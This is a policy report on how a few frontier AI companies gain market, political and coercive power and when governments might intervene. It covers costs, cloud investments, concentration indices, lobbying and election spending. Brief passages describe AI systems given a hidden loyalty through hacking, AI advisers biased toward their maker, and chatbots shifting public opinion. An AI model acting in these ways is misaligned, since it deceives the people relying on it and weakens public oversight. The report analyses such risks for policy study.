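# Power concentration in private AI companies, and when governments should intervene

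## What does it mean for an AI company to hold power?

A handful of private companies, usually called frontier developers, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They sell access to these models to individuals, businesses and governments, and also use them internally, including to write the software for the next models. Their influence has grown mostly through ordinary steps such as contracts, investment, lobbying and product launches. Critics, and some of the companies' own leaders, worry that these steps could lead to power concentration, in which a small group holds a growing share of the ability to decide outcomes for everyone else. Governments find it hard to know whether and when to step in, partly because no single contract or launch looks like a seizure of power.

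In this debate, power means the ability to decide outcomes for others. The AI governance researchers Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe it as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". They borrow the part about resistance from the sociologist Max Weber. A company whose product everyone likes may get its way only because it is popular, so the test of its power is whether it still gets its way when a customer, a rival or a ministry objects.

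### Four kinds of power

Market power is the ability to set prices and terms without losing customers who would rather go elsewhere. Nvidia has market power because it designs most of the chips that developers use to train AI models, and a developer that dislikes the price has few other places to buy.

Political influence is the ability to shape public rules and the debate behind them. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay and a proposed framework under which the US government could block dangerous AI. Few people can present draft regulations to US policymakers and get news coverage the same day. The proposal may be entirely sincere, and it would bind Anthropic too, but Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), expected new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its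 own dominance.

A company may also hold power by controlling something that others cannot give up without serious loss. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted use of its AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts military contractors from doing business with it, according to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Anthropic could put pressure on the government by withholding its models, and the government could put pressure on Anthropic by restricting its contractors.

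The ability to coerce, meaning to make people comply by threatening harm, is the rarest of the four in private hands. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model comes close to supplying it. *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (Leath, 2026) reports that in testing, Mythos could exploit thousands of flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and that the company never released it widely. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said that if China had built such a model first, "they would have used it to attack us." A company with such a tool has the capacity to coerce even if it never threatens anyone, and everyone else is relying on its restraint.

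Stead and Hobbs divide power differently, into political, economic, military and "epistemic" forms, the last meaning control over what people know and believe. This report includes epistemic power under political influence, though it doesn't fit perfectly, because a chatbot that millions of people consult every day could shift opinion without anyone at the company having a political aim. One kind of power can also lead to another. Profits pay for lobbying, and an agency that cannot do without a supplier will bargain less hard over the rules that supplier has to follow.

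### Why size alone is not the complaint

AI companies are not yet extraordinarily large. No company earns as much as 1% of world GDP, and no country earns more than a quarter of it, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Many very large firms sell groceries or insurance, and people don't see them as a threat to self-government.

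The complaint about private power is that companies make decisions that bind people who have no way to challenge them, and the remedy is accountability. A company is accountable when it has to explain its decisions to someone who can overrule or punish it. Explaining them to people who can do nothing about them is not enough. Customers who can leave, shareholders who can vote, courts and regulators all provide some accountability, as do voters, to whom regulators ultimately answer.

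Anthropic's stock market listing shows that one group can hold most of a company's voting power while another elects most of its board. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that, under the plan the company filed on 26 October 2026, Amodei and six others hold 50.1% of the voting power through a single special share. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. Amodei has said that the company's governance allows for his dismissal, according to *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO* (TweakTown).

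So some accountability exists inside the company, but the listing mainly gave outsiders information. Anthropic had to publish its finances, risks and voting arrangements, but a member of the public who buys a share cannot outvote the founders. This structure is defensible because, as Popular AI noted, it could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns, and it might also protect costly safety work. But that defence concerns only investors. Someone who loses a job to Claude, or whose government relies on it, has no vote in Anthropic under any share structure and has to look to public authorities instead.

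### The layers of the industry and its owners

The AI industry has roughly four layers. The bottom layer is chips, where Nvidia dominates design and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. The second is cloud computing, where companies rent out data centres full of those chips. Stead and Hobbs estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google account for over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. The third layer is frontier developers, which train the models. The top layer is applications, the products that businesses build on a model, such as a coding assistant or a contract search tool. A firm's power at any layer depends largely on how easily the firms in the layers above and below could replace it.

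Some companies operate at several layers of the AI industry. Google rents out computing capacity and trains its own Gemini models, and in June 2026 it also held roughly 14% of Anthropic, a direct competitor, under a contractual cap of 15% (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also cited estimates that put Amazon's stake in the mid-to-high teens. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock on 20 November, when Google also invested about $10 billion. Developers also move into applications. When Anthropic released Claude Cowork tools for sales and finance in February 2026, investors who feared for existing software firms sold about a trillion dollars' worth of software stocks, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026).

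The main American frontier developers in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Voting rights are a better guide to who controls them than shareholdings are. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes, and Mark Zuckerberg has similar control over Meta. Elon Musk's xAI has merged with SpaceX (24/7 Wall St., *$960 Billion*, 2026), the rocket company that Musk also controls. Anthropic has a similar share structure, with five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale. Lichtenberg (2026) traced the resemblance in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. OpenAI is the exception. Its restructuring in October 2025 left a nonprofit foundation in control of the business and gave Microsoft a stake of about 27%.

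China has its own AI developers, including Alibaba, a listed e-commerce company; Moonshot AI, a start-up; and DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund. They often publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This gives the developers less control over users, although users still need the chips to run a large model.

### From concentrated markets to "extreme power concentration"

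Power concentration comes in degrees. In the mildest cases, a few sellers share a market, as with airlines or mobile phone networks, and competition authorities have long experience with this. In more concentrated cases, the sellers also help write the rules that govern them, and governments struggle to function without these companies. Researchers call the most severe cases extreme power concentration, and two published definitions of it are worth comparing.

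Stead and Hobbs set three conditions. AI has to enable one actor or a small group to acquire the power, the group has to use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result has to become entrenched as a self-reinforcing order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". 80,000 Hours describes a world in which a small number of people have "the power to make all of the important decisions about the future". Even a successful coup against the most powerful government on Earth would not meet that standard, because no single institution makes all of those decisions today. Stead and Hobbs require less complete control, but their definition includes permanence, which 80,000 Hours treats as a likely consequence.

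The three conditions also give a rough measure of where the industry stands now. Part of the first already holds, since access to chips and to the strongest models is very uneven. The second does not hold, because over two billion people live in electoral democracies and AI companies have not taken away their vote. The third does not hold either, since several rivals compete at the frontier and the Pentagon was able to retaliate against Anthropic when the two fell out. The industry is therefore well short of the extreme, but it goes beyond ordinary market concentration because the same few firms sell to the military, propose the laws that will govern them and decide who gets to use their strongest models.

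The likelihood of the extreme outcome at the far end of the scale is very uncertain. 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world but calls the economic routes to it "quite speculative". It concedes that power might stay spread out by default if automated AI research never produces a runaway lead, if competition keeps good models widely available, or if voters and legislatures, who have a great deal to lose, defend their position in time. The evidence is much better for the middle of the scale, which a reader can care about even while doubting the extreme outcome entirely.

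### Sudden or gradual, deliberate or unplanned

Researchers sort the possible paths in two ways, one of which is by speed. Stead and Hobbs describe how a gap in access to advanced AI could open gradually, as one company gains a small lead and reinforces it year after year. It could open rapidly, if AI systems that do AI research build successors that are even better at it. Or it could open all at once, if someone hacks the systems, gives them a hidden loyalty, or takes control of them by force or by law.

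These cases also differ in intent. In a power grab, somebody deliberately sets out to take over an institution, whereas economic forces can concentrate power without anyone planning it. If AI companies came to pay most of a country's taxes, its government would have less incentive to look after everyone else, whether or not any executive wanted that. Bias in AI advisers, another example from 80,000 Hours, could arise either because a company deliberately trained its models to favour its interests or because nobody checked whether they did.

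Harm can be gradual and deliberate, or sudden and unplanned. An elected leader can deliberately dismantle the courts over ten years. Companies racing one another could badly damage public debate within months by flooding it with persuasive AI, without anyone intending it.

Real cases would probably mix these categories, which is why some researchers treat both distinctions as spectrums and see little use in drawing strict boundaries. Wealth that builds up without a plan makes a later power grab easier, and a power grab makes it easier to gather more wealth. 80,000 Hours describes a hypothetical company, Apex AI, which supplies the computer systems for a government council on AI and gets three of its nine seats. Over the years, its models draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options. Its executives eventually become powerful enough to seize the council, but they don't, because they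 already get the decisions they want. It would be hard to say when this became a takeover, or how much of it anyone had planned at the start.

### Leaders who share the concern

Some of the people who run these companies say they are worried too, Amodei most often. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is unclear whether its institutions are mature enough to use it. After discussing authoritarian governments, he called AI companies "the next tier of risk" because they control large data centres, train the frontier models, know best how to use them, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could in principle "brainwash" (quoted at length in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He concluded that the governance of AI companies "deserves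 a lot of scrutiny". He also warned about personal fortunes in the trillions and the political influence that comes with them. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

Amodei made similar remarks before and after the January essay. Two months before it, he told *60 Minutes* that the heads of big technology companies should make fewer of the decisions about AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*). In February 2026 he told a podcast that the concentration of power in the industry had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident", Angelo reported. In September, in a clip posted by the journalist Rupar (2026), he called it "very strange" that a private company was building this technology at all and said that the government and the public needed a stake. But he did not want the state to take over and preferred some form of joint governance, according to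 *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026).

In August, the investor Gavin Baker repeated a second-hand story that Amodei expected Anthropic to become perhaps the only private company in the world. Amodei replied that AI does tend to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing capacity, but denied that only one or a few companies would be left (Fortune, 2026).

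Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made similar-sounding remarks, but they mostly concern whether humans control AI rather than which humans do. He told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that powerful AI should remain under human control, and in November he called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, set those comments beside Amodei's insistence the same month that AI stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". An AI system that obeyed seven founders perfectly would be under human control, but that is more or less what people who worry about power concentration fear.

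Statements of unease from company leaders are weak evidence about how large the danger is, and they give no outsider the ability to overrule anyone. Amodei says that warning about risks is against Anthropic's commercial interest, while critics see such warnings as marketing or an attempt to keep out smaller rivals. The share structure also invites scepticism, since a chief executive who was uneasy about so few people holding so much power took the company public on terms that gave seven people a majority of the votes. This doesn't prove bad faith, because founders might reasonably trust themselves more than they trust the stock market.

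Two questions remain. How does a company's power over other people grow when each step is lawful and most are popular? And which fact or event should prompt a government to respond?

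## Why are so few companies able to build the most capable AI?

Training a frontier model costs a great deal before anyone pays to use it, while each answer from the finished model costs very little. Industries with that pattern of costs, such as operating systems, tend to end up with few firms. In AI, shortages of chips and electricity further limit the number of competitors, as do cloud companies' investments in the developers they supply.

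### The cost of training

The estimated cost of training OpenAI's GPT models rose roughly ten-thousandfold in six years. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, $4–5 million on GPT-3 in 2020, $60–100 million on GPT-4 in 2023 and around $500 million on GPT-4.5 in early 2025. These are outside estimates, since companies rarely publish the real figures. In April 2024, Amodei predicted that a single training run would cost $5–10 billion by 2025 or 2026.

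Suppose a training run costs $5 billion, the low end of that forecast. A company with 10 million customers has to recover $500 from each of them, while one with 500 million has to recover only $10. The larger company can undercut the smaller one and still have money left for the next model. *Neural Network Effects*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), explains that one model can also serve many trades, from copyediting to medical diagnosis, so its developer spreads the cost over all of them.

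The later a company enters, the more it has to spend. Grogan cites research that found frontier training costs grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate, a company that enters three years late would pay about fourteen times as much.

That trend may not last. OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less computing power than GPT-4.5 in the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. OpenAI got better results by putting more work into the later stages. Grogan concludes that frontier capability no longer requires an enormous first stage. That may be right, but some of the cost has only moved from training to use, because newer models reason at length before they answer and so need more chips to run.

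Few companies have enough money to build the most capable AI. Anthropic reported about $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI took in about $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). In February, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and by November it was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described the first instalment. A start-up with $1 billion could pay for between a tenth and a fifth of one training run at the cost Amodei predicted.

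### Chips, electricity and people

Even developers with enough money cannot buy computing capacity when suppliers have run out of it. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, describes how developers waited months to rent AI chips in 2023. One told reporters that it was impossible to get them without an existing contract or payment in advance. FTC staff also obtained an internal document in which a cloud company complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips. In another, a cloud company admitted that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups, which needed many chips for short periods and could not sign long contracts.

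The documents are two or three years old, and the shortage may have eased for some buyers since. But in any shortage, suppliers have reason to favour customers who commit to large orders for years ahead. Switching away from Nvidia's chips is also difficult, because Nvidia's widely used programming software, CUDA, works only with Nvidia hardware. Amazon, Microsoft and Google design alternatives, but when the FTC staff wrote their report, developers could only rent those chips from the company that had designed them. By early 2026 Anthropic had committed to buying Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Grogan, so the largest customers, at least, are no longer limited to renting.

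Electricity has become a similar constraint. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) describes how Ireland's utility regulator adopted a new policy on connecting data centres because demand was growing quickly, and how a lack of grid capacity has delayed housing in parts of London. Large companies cope with this much better than small ones because they can reserve power years ahead or move a project to another country.

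Skilled researchers are scarce too. In 2024 Microsoft, Google and Amazon each hired the head of an AI start-up (Inflection, Character.AI and Adept respectively) and licensed the start-up's technology, without buying the company. Such a deal can weaken a young rival about as much as a takeover would.

Data is probably a weaker barrier. INET argues that developers are running out of public text, which gives an edge to companies that own large collections of their users' writing and pictures. Grogan replies that most training text still comes from the public internet, where any well-equipped team can collect it.

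### Cloud companies that fund their own customers

The largest cloud companies have invested in the AI developers that rent computing power from them. By January 2025, Microsoft had put $13.75 billion into OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion into Anthropic, according to public reports collected by FTC staff. The FTC noted that all three also build their own AI models.

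Much of this money returns to the investor. In September 2023 Amazon announced a first investment of $4 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. Amazon would get its cash back as revenue and keep its shares in Anthropic, an arrangement that FTC staff call "circular spending". By February 2026 Amazon valued its stake, which had cost $8 billion, at $60.6 billion, using internal models because the shares had no market price. Grogan sees the arrangement as a way of inflating valuations, since an investor who also sells computing power has little reason to tell a developer to use less of it.

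Developers also benefit, because they get computing power at a discount and reach business customers through the cloud company's catalogue. A young company that needs billions of dollars' worth of chips may have no better offer.

FTC staff worried that a cloud company in one of these deals might hold back chips from developers other than its partner. They also worried that exclusivity clauses and spending commitments could make it hard for the partner to leave. The cloud company also learns much about its partner's models, customers and finances, which it could use to build competing products. Some agreements left open the possibility that the cloud company would later buy the developer outright.

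The FTC's staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and said that judging the effect on competition would require evidence from other companies. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, went further in the agency's press release, saying the partnerships can "create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs".

Competition regulators have since taken little action. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority had already closed its cases on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and on Microsoft's deal with Inflection, when the FTC staff published their report. The US administration changed the same month. That August, the law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still called the report's significance uncertain.

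When the FTC did turn to the developers, it looked at potential consumer harms and safety incidents. On 30 September 2026, Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. In October the agency demanded their records on safety incidents, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*. *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) also mentions FTC scrutiny of AI deals but gives no details. Meanwhile the deals have grown. In November 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic stock, roughly four times the total it had reportedly invested in the company by January 2025.

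### Customers who stay, and models that help build models

Some customers find it hard to leave an AI company. A bank that has connected Claude to its records, checked it for security and trained its staff to use it would have to repeat much of that work to switch to Gemini. Individuals also get used to one system. In *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) extend this concern to businesses that build on these models, arguing that control of the infrastructure will decide whether entrepreneurs or a few large companies create the next applications.

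Customers may be less stuck than they seem. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in one quarter of 2026 after it released better models and cut its prices sharply, and business customers came to supply more than half of its revenue (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*). Some of that growth must have come from new customers or from existing ones who bought more, so it doesn't show how many people left a rival. Still, a company that had fallen behind won a lot of business quickly.

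Developers also use their models to write software and run experiments for the next model. INET calls this an "intelligence feedback loop". A company that is one month ahead gets a better assistant first, finishes its next model sooner and might then be two months ahead, especially if it keeps its best model to itself. Whether the gap widens depends on how quickly rivals can learn from the leader's products and published research. The loop does not yet seem strong enough to give one company a lasting lead. In 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI by some measures, but OpenAI then regained momentum while Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from more than 140% to about 47%.

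### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent score 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so four equal firms would score only 2,500.

The US merger guidelines of 2023 define a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. A high score isn't illegal, but a merger in such a market is presumed harmful if it adds more than 100 points. The increase is twice the product of the two firms' shares, so if the firms with 20 and 10 per cent merged, the index would rise by 400, to 3,400.

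Applying the index to AI requires choosing a market first. The best company figures for 2026 are the third-quarter revenues of Anthropic and OpenAI, which give shares of 63% and 37% if no other company is counted. The two companies calculate revenue differently, and Blake reports that OpenAI cut its annualised revenue figure from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of accounting. These accounting differences hardly affect the index, because a market with two firms scores at least 5,000 however they divide it.

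A market made up of only Anthropic and OpenAI is artificial. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers also compete with them, and Google and Meta sell AI inside much larger businesses, which makes their AI revenue hard to separate. The table therefore includes two hypothetical cases in which Anthropic and OpenAI together hold half of a wider market. For computing capacity, it uses the three big cloud companies' combined share of two-thirds, on the assumption that the three are equal in size. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, also gives the two-thirds figure in Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025).

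| Market | Shares (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI alone, third-quarter revenue | 63, 37 | about 5,300 |
| Wider model market with ten small rivals (invented) | 31.5, 18.5, ten of 5 | about 1,580 |
| Wider model market with one large rival (invented) | 31.5, 18.5, 30, four of 5 | about 2,330 |
| AI computing capacity, remainder split among very small firms | three of 22.2 | about 1,480 |
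| AI computing capacity, remainder held by one firm | three of 22.2, one of 33.3 | about 2,590 |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC at 90 | at least 8,100 |

Advanced chip manufacturing is highly concentrated by any measure. Lawyers could argue in good faith over whether AI models and computing capacity are also highly concentrated, because outsiders lack most of the figures needed to settle the question, such as Google's share.

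The index also treats every firm as independent. It would count Google and Anthropic as rivals even though Google owns a large stake in Anthropic and rents it computing power. Similarly, Marciniak argues that customers may see several competing models that all run on the same few clouds and chips.

### Cheap rivals and open-weight models

There is a strong case that this market is competitive. By October 2024, fourteen companies had built models better than the original GPT-4, which had no rival nineteen months earlier. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92% in the same period, and INET cites observers who thought the leading developers were barely covering the cost of running their models. *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (Doctorow, 2026) suggests that the American giants would love to stop fighting one another and to be protected from China. They would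 have less need for either if they were secure monopolists.

DeepSeek posed the biggest challenge to the idea that only a few companies can afford to build the most capable AI. In January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight model that matched or beat OpenAI's o1 at reasoning, for a reported training cost of under $6 million. One of its methods was to activate only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at each step, which greatly reduces the computing power needed. DeepSeek published its methods, so others could copy them. The $6 million covered only the final training run of the underlying model, excluding earlier research and experiments, so a newcomer could not have built R1 for that sum. But the gap between that figure and the billions in Amodei's forecast is too large for these omitted costs alone to explain.

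Companies in several countries have since released other open-weight models. Alibaba and Zhipu AI publish theirs in China. In France, Mistral released a model with a trillion parameters in October 2026 (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, 2026).

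A customer with simple tasks may reasonably accept that trade-off, which limits what the leading companies can charge for ordinary work. Open weights also let a government keep using its copy of a model when the developer changes its terms or goes bankrupt, which is why Grogan expects states to prefer open-weight models.

Grogan went further in March 2026, declaring that the era of companies built on expensive models was over and that the financing behind their valuations was collapsing. But within eight months, investors were discussing valuing Anthropic at almost four times its February price, and its revenue had more than doubled in one quarter and then risen by almost half in the next. Investors can be wrong, but paying customers evidently still saw a difference between the best model and a cheap one that was nearly as good.

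Open models may also spread software more widely than they spread power. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) points out that open models will not do much to decentralise power if the best closed models keep their lead, or if people need a lot of capital to profit from the open ones. Both conditions hold to some degree in late 2026. Ergo complicates matters further, because Amazon is one of the three big cloud companies and a large shareholder in Anthropic. A free model from Amazon may hurt other developers and still bring business to Amazon's data centres.

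AI developers compete with each other, which has made AI cheaper. Their suppliers face less competition and can earn money whichever developer's model is most successful.

### What a crash could change

All of this evidence comes from a boom, when investors were willing to fund several rivals at once. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warned that a crash like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. In 1873 the failure of Jay Cooke's bank set off a crash that ruined more than a hundred American railways and began a five-year depression. The AI build-out is on course to take up a larger share of the economy than the railway boom did, according to a Brookings paper that Tiarsmith (2026) describes in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*.

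A developer that spends more than it earns survives only while investors keep supplying money. If they stop, it has to sell itself, or its chips and contracts, to someone with cash. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have large profits from advertising, software and retail, so they could buy when nobody else can. They already hold stakes in the most likely targets. US merger policy also makes some allowance for buying a company that would otherwise fail, so a crash could make takeovers easier to approve. Wheeler and Baer have argued that after-the-fact antitrust enforcement is too slow for technology markets.

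AI companies showed signs of strain in late 2026. Hernandez (2026), in *Everyone's Worried AI Will Kill Everything. The Giants Are Waiting*, described a $2.5 trillion sell-off at the start of November and expected the big technology companies to take over what the younger ones had built. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was running nearly 20% below its projections. OpenAI was still a huge business, and two months of flat revenue do not amount to a collapse.

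Wheeler's outcome is plausible, but a crash could also spread ownership. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, compares the boom to the late 1990s, when telephone companies laid too much fibre-optic cable. Investors lost fortunes, but the cable remained useful. Nandlall expects that an AI crash could leave cheap assets in the hands of utilities and infrastructure funds, which might then rent computing power to anyone. A new developer would then find it easier to get chips than in 2026. But it would still need investors willing to pay for training, and they would be hard to find just after a crash.

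## How do AI companies gain influence over public rules and debate?

Companies that spend billions of dollars on a model have a lot to gain or lose from the rules on it, and they have the money and technical knowledge to shape those rules. They lobby officials, pay for election advertising, hire people from government, fund research, and supply facts that officials cannot easily get elsewhere. Most of this is legal, and some of it improves the rules.

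### Lobbying

A company's lobbyists explain to officials how a bill would affect the company, suggest different wording and answer technical questions. Congressional staff cover many subjects, so a lobbyist who brings workable wording saves them time, and some of that wording ends up in law.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. The campaign group Issue One counted 324 lobbyists paid by Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress.

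Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter, a record for the company. Its lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and met members of both houses of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). This spending was less than 0.02% of Anthropic's revenue. Lobbying costs a frontier developer very little relative to its revenue, so its spending is a poor guide to its influence.

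Companies also spend more on lobbying when they feel threatened. POGO noted that members of Congress have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills in the current session, and that about half aim to reduce harms. Lobbying firms had already earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

### Election spending

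Since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, American companies and rich individuals have been able to give unlimited sums to super PACs, committees that campaign for or against candidates without coordinating with them. AI companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and other political groups before the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The Center wants to end such unlimited spending.

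The AI industry borrowed its approach to election spending from cryptocurrency companies, which built a very large fund, spent it against candidates who wanted strict rules, and rewarded allies in both parties. Such a fund can have an effect even when unspent, because a legislator who has seen a super PAC spend against a colleague may avoid the issue of regulation.

But AI companies did not all want the same rules. The first big AI political network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and from investors in OpenAI. A rival network, Public First, launched a few months later and says it supports tighter regulation. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with it, on condition that none of the money went to elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from election filings that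 the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, where parties choose their candidates.

The networks spent $21.3 million of that sum on a single candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June. It is hard to tell how much the spending contributed to the loss, because the networks spent both for and against Bores, and voters had other reasons to prefer Lasher. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis.

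The networks then became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and Leading the Future still had $34 million in hand. Campaign finance experts thought the industry had noticed how unpopular it was. In a Gallup poll that the Campaign Legal Center cites, 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area.

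In November, AI super PACs lost their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called this "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, though it had an interest in saying so. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million, about $80 million of it from AI super PACs, and that most of their spending in competitive races supported losing candidates.

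Super PACs can still report high success rates after a result like that. The main crypto super PAC, Fairshake, advertised wins in 86 of 93 races. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. Money for a safe candidate doesn't change who sits in Congress, but it may earn the winner's goodwill. The industry may also have more success influencing technical definitions in bills than it had at the polls, because voters who dislike data centres are unlikely to follow those arguments.

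### Staff, research and the press

An official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason not to anger it, and a former official who joins one knows whom to contact in government. But governments need people who understand AI models, and many of those people work for the companies that build them.

There is little evidence on how often people move between government and AI companies. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, found ten cases in 100 news articles: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. The French case was Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder in and adviser to Mistral. In four of the ten cases, officials owned stakes in companies while in office. These were prominent cases that journalists had reported, so they don't show how common the practice is. People also leave government to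 work for the industry's critics. Sarah Myers West advised the FTC on AI and is now managing director of the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against concentrated power in the industry.

Companies also pay for university research, sponsor conferences and employ academics part-time. Funders rarely dictate results, but their grants affect which questions researchers can afford to study. Myers West argues in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* that a few firms increasingly define what earns prestige in the field and what counts as progress.

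Readers cannot allow for an author's industry ties if they don't know about them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) discusses an earlier article that called for AI policy to rest on science and evidence, and points out that five of that article's seventeen authors had business affiliations it did not disclose, one of them as Meta's vice president of AI research. Their argument could still be right, but a policymaker might read it differently after learning who employed them. Critics of the industry have funders too. Birhane's lab, for example, takes grants from several foundations, which the paper lists.

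The press also quotes company employees more than civil society groups. Birhane and colleagues cite a study that found 67% of the quotations in the *New York Times*'s AI coverage came from technology companies and 6% from civil society groups.

### Who supplies the facts

A regulator that wants developers to run a safety test before they release a model has to know how long the test takes, what it costs and how often models fail it. If the developers say the test takes six months, the regulator may have no independent way to check.

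Specialists worry about this kind of influence more than about donations. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews from early 2024 with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, the experts said that industry influenced which problems officials considered. They mentioned direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control over which information reached officials in 9. The sample is small and the answers are impressions, but much of this activity happens in private, and researchers have few other ways to study it.

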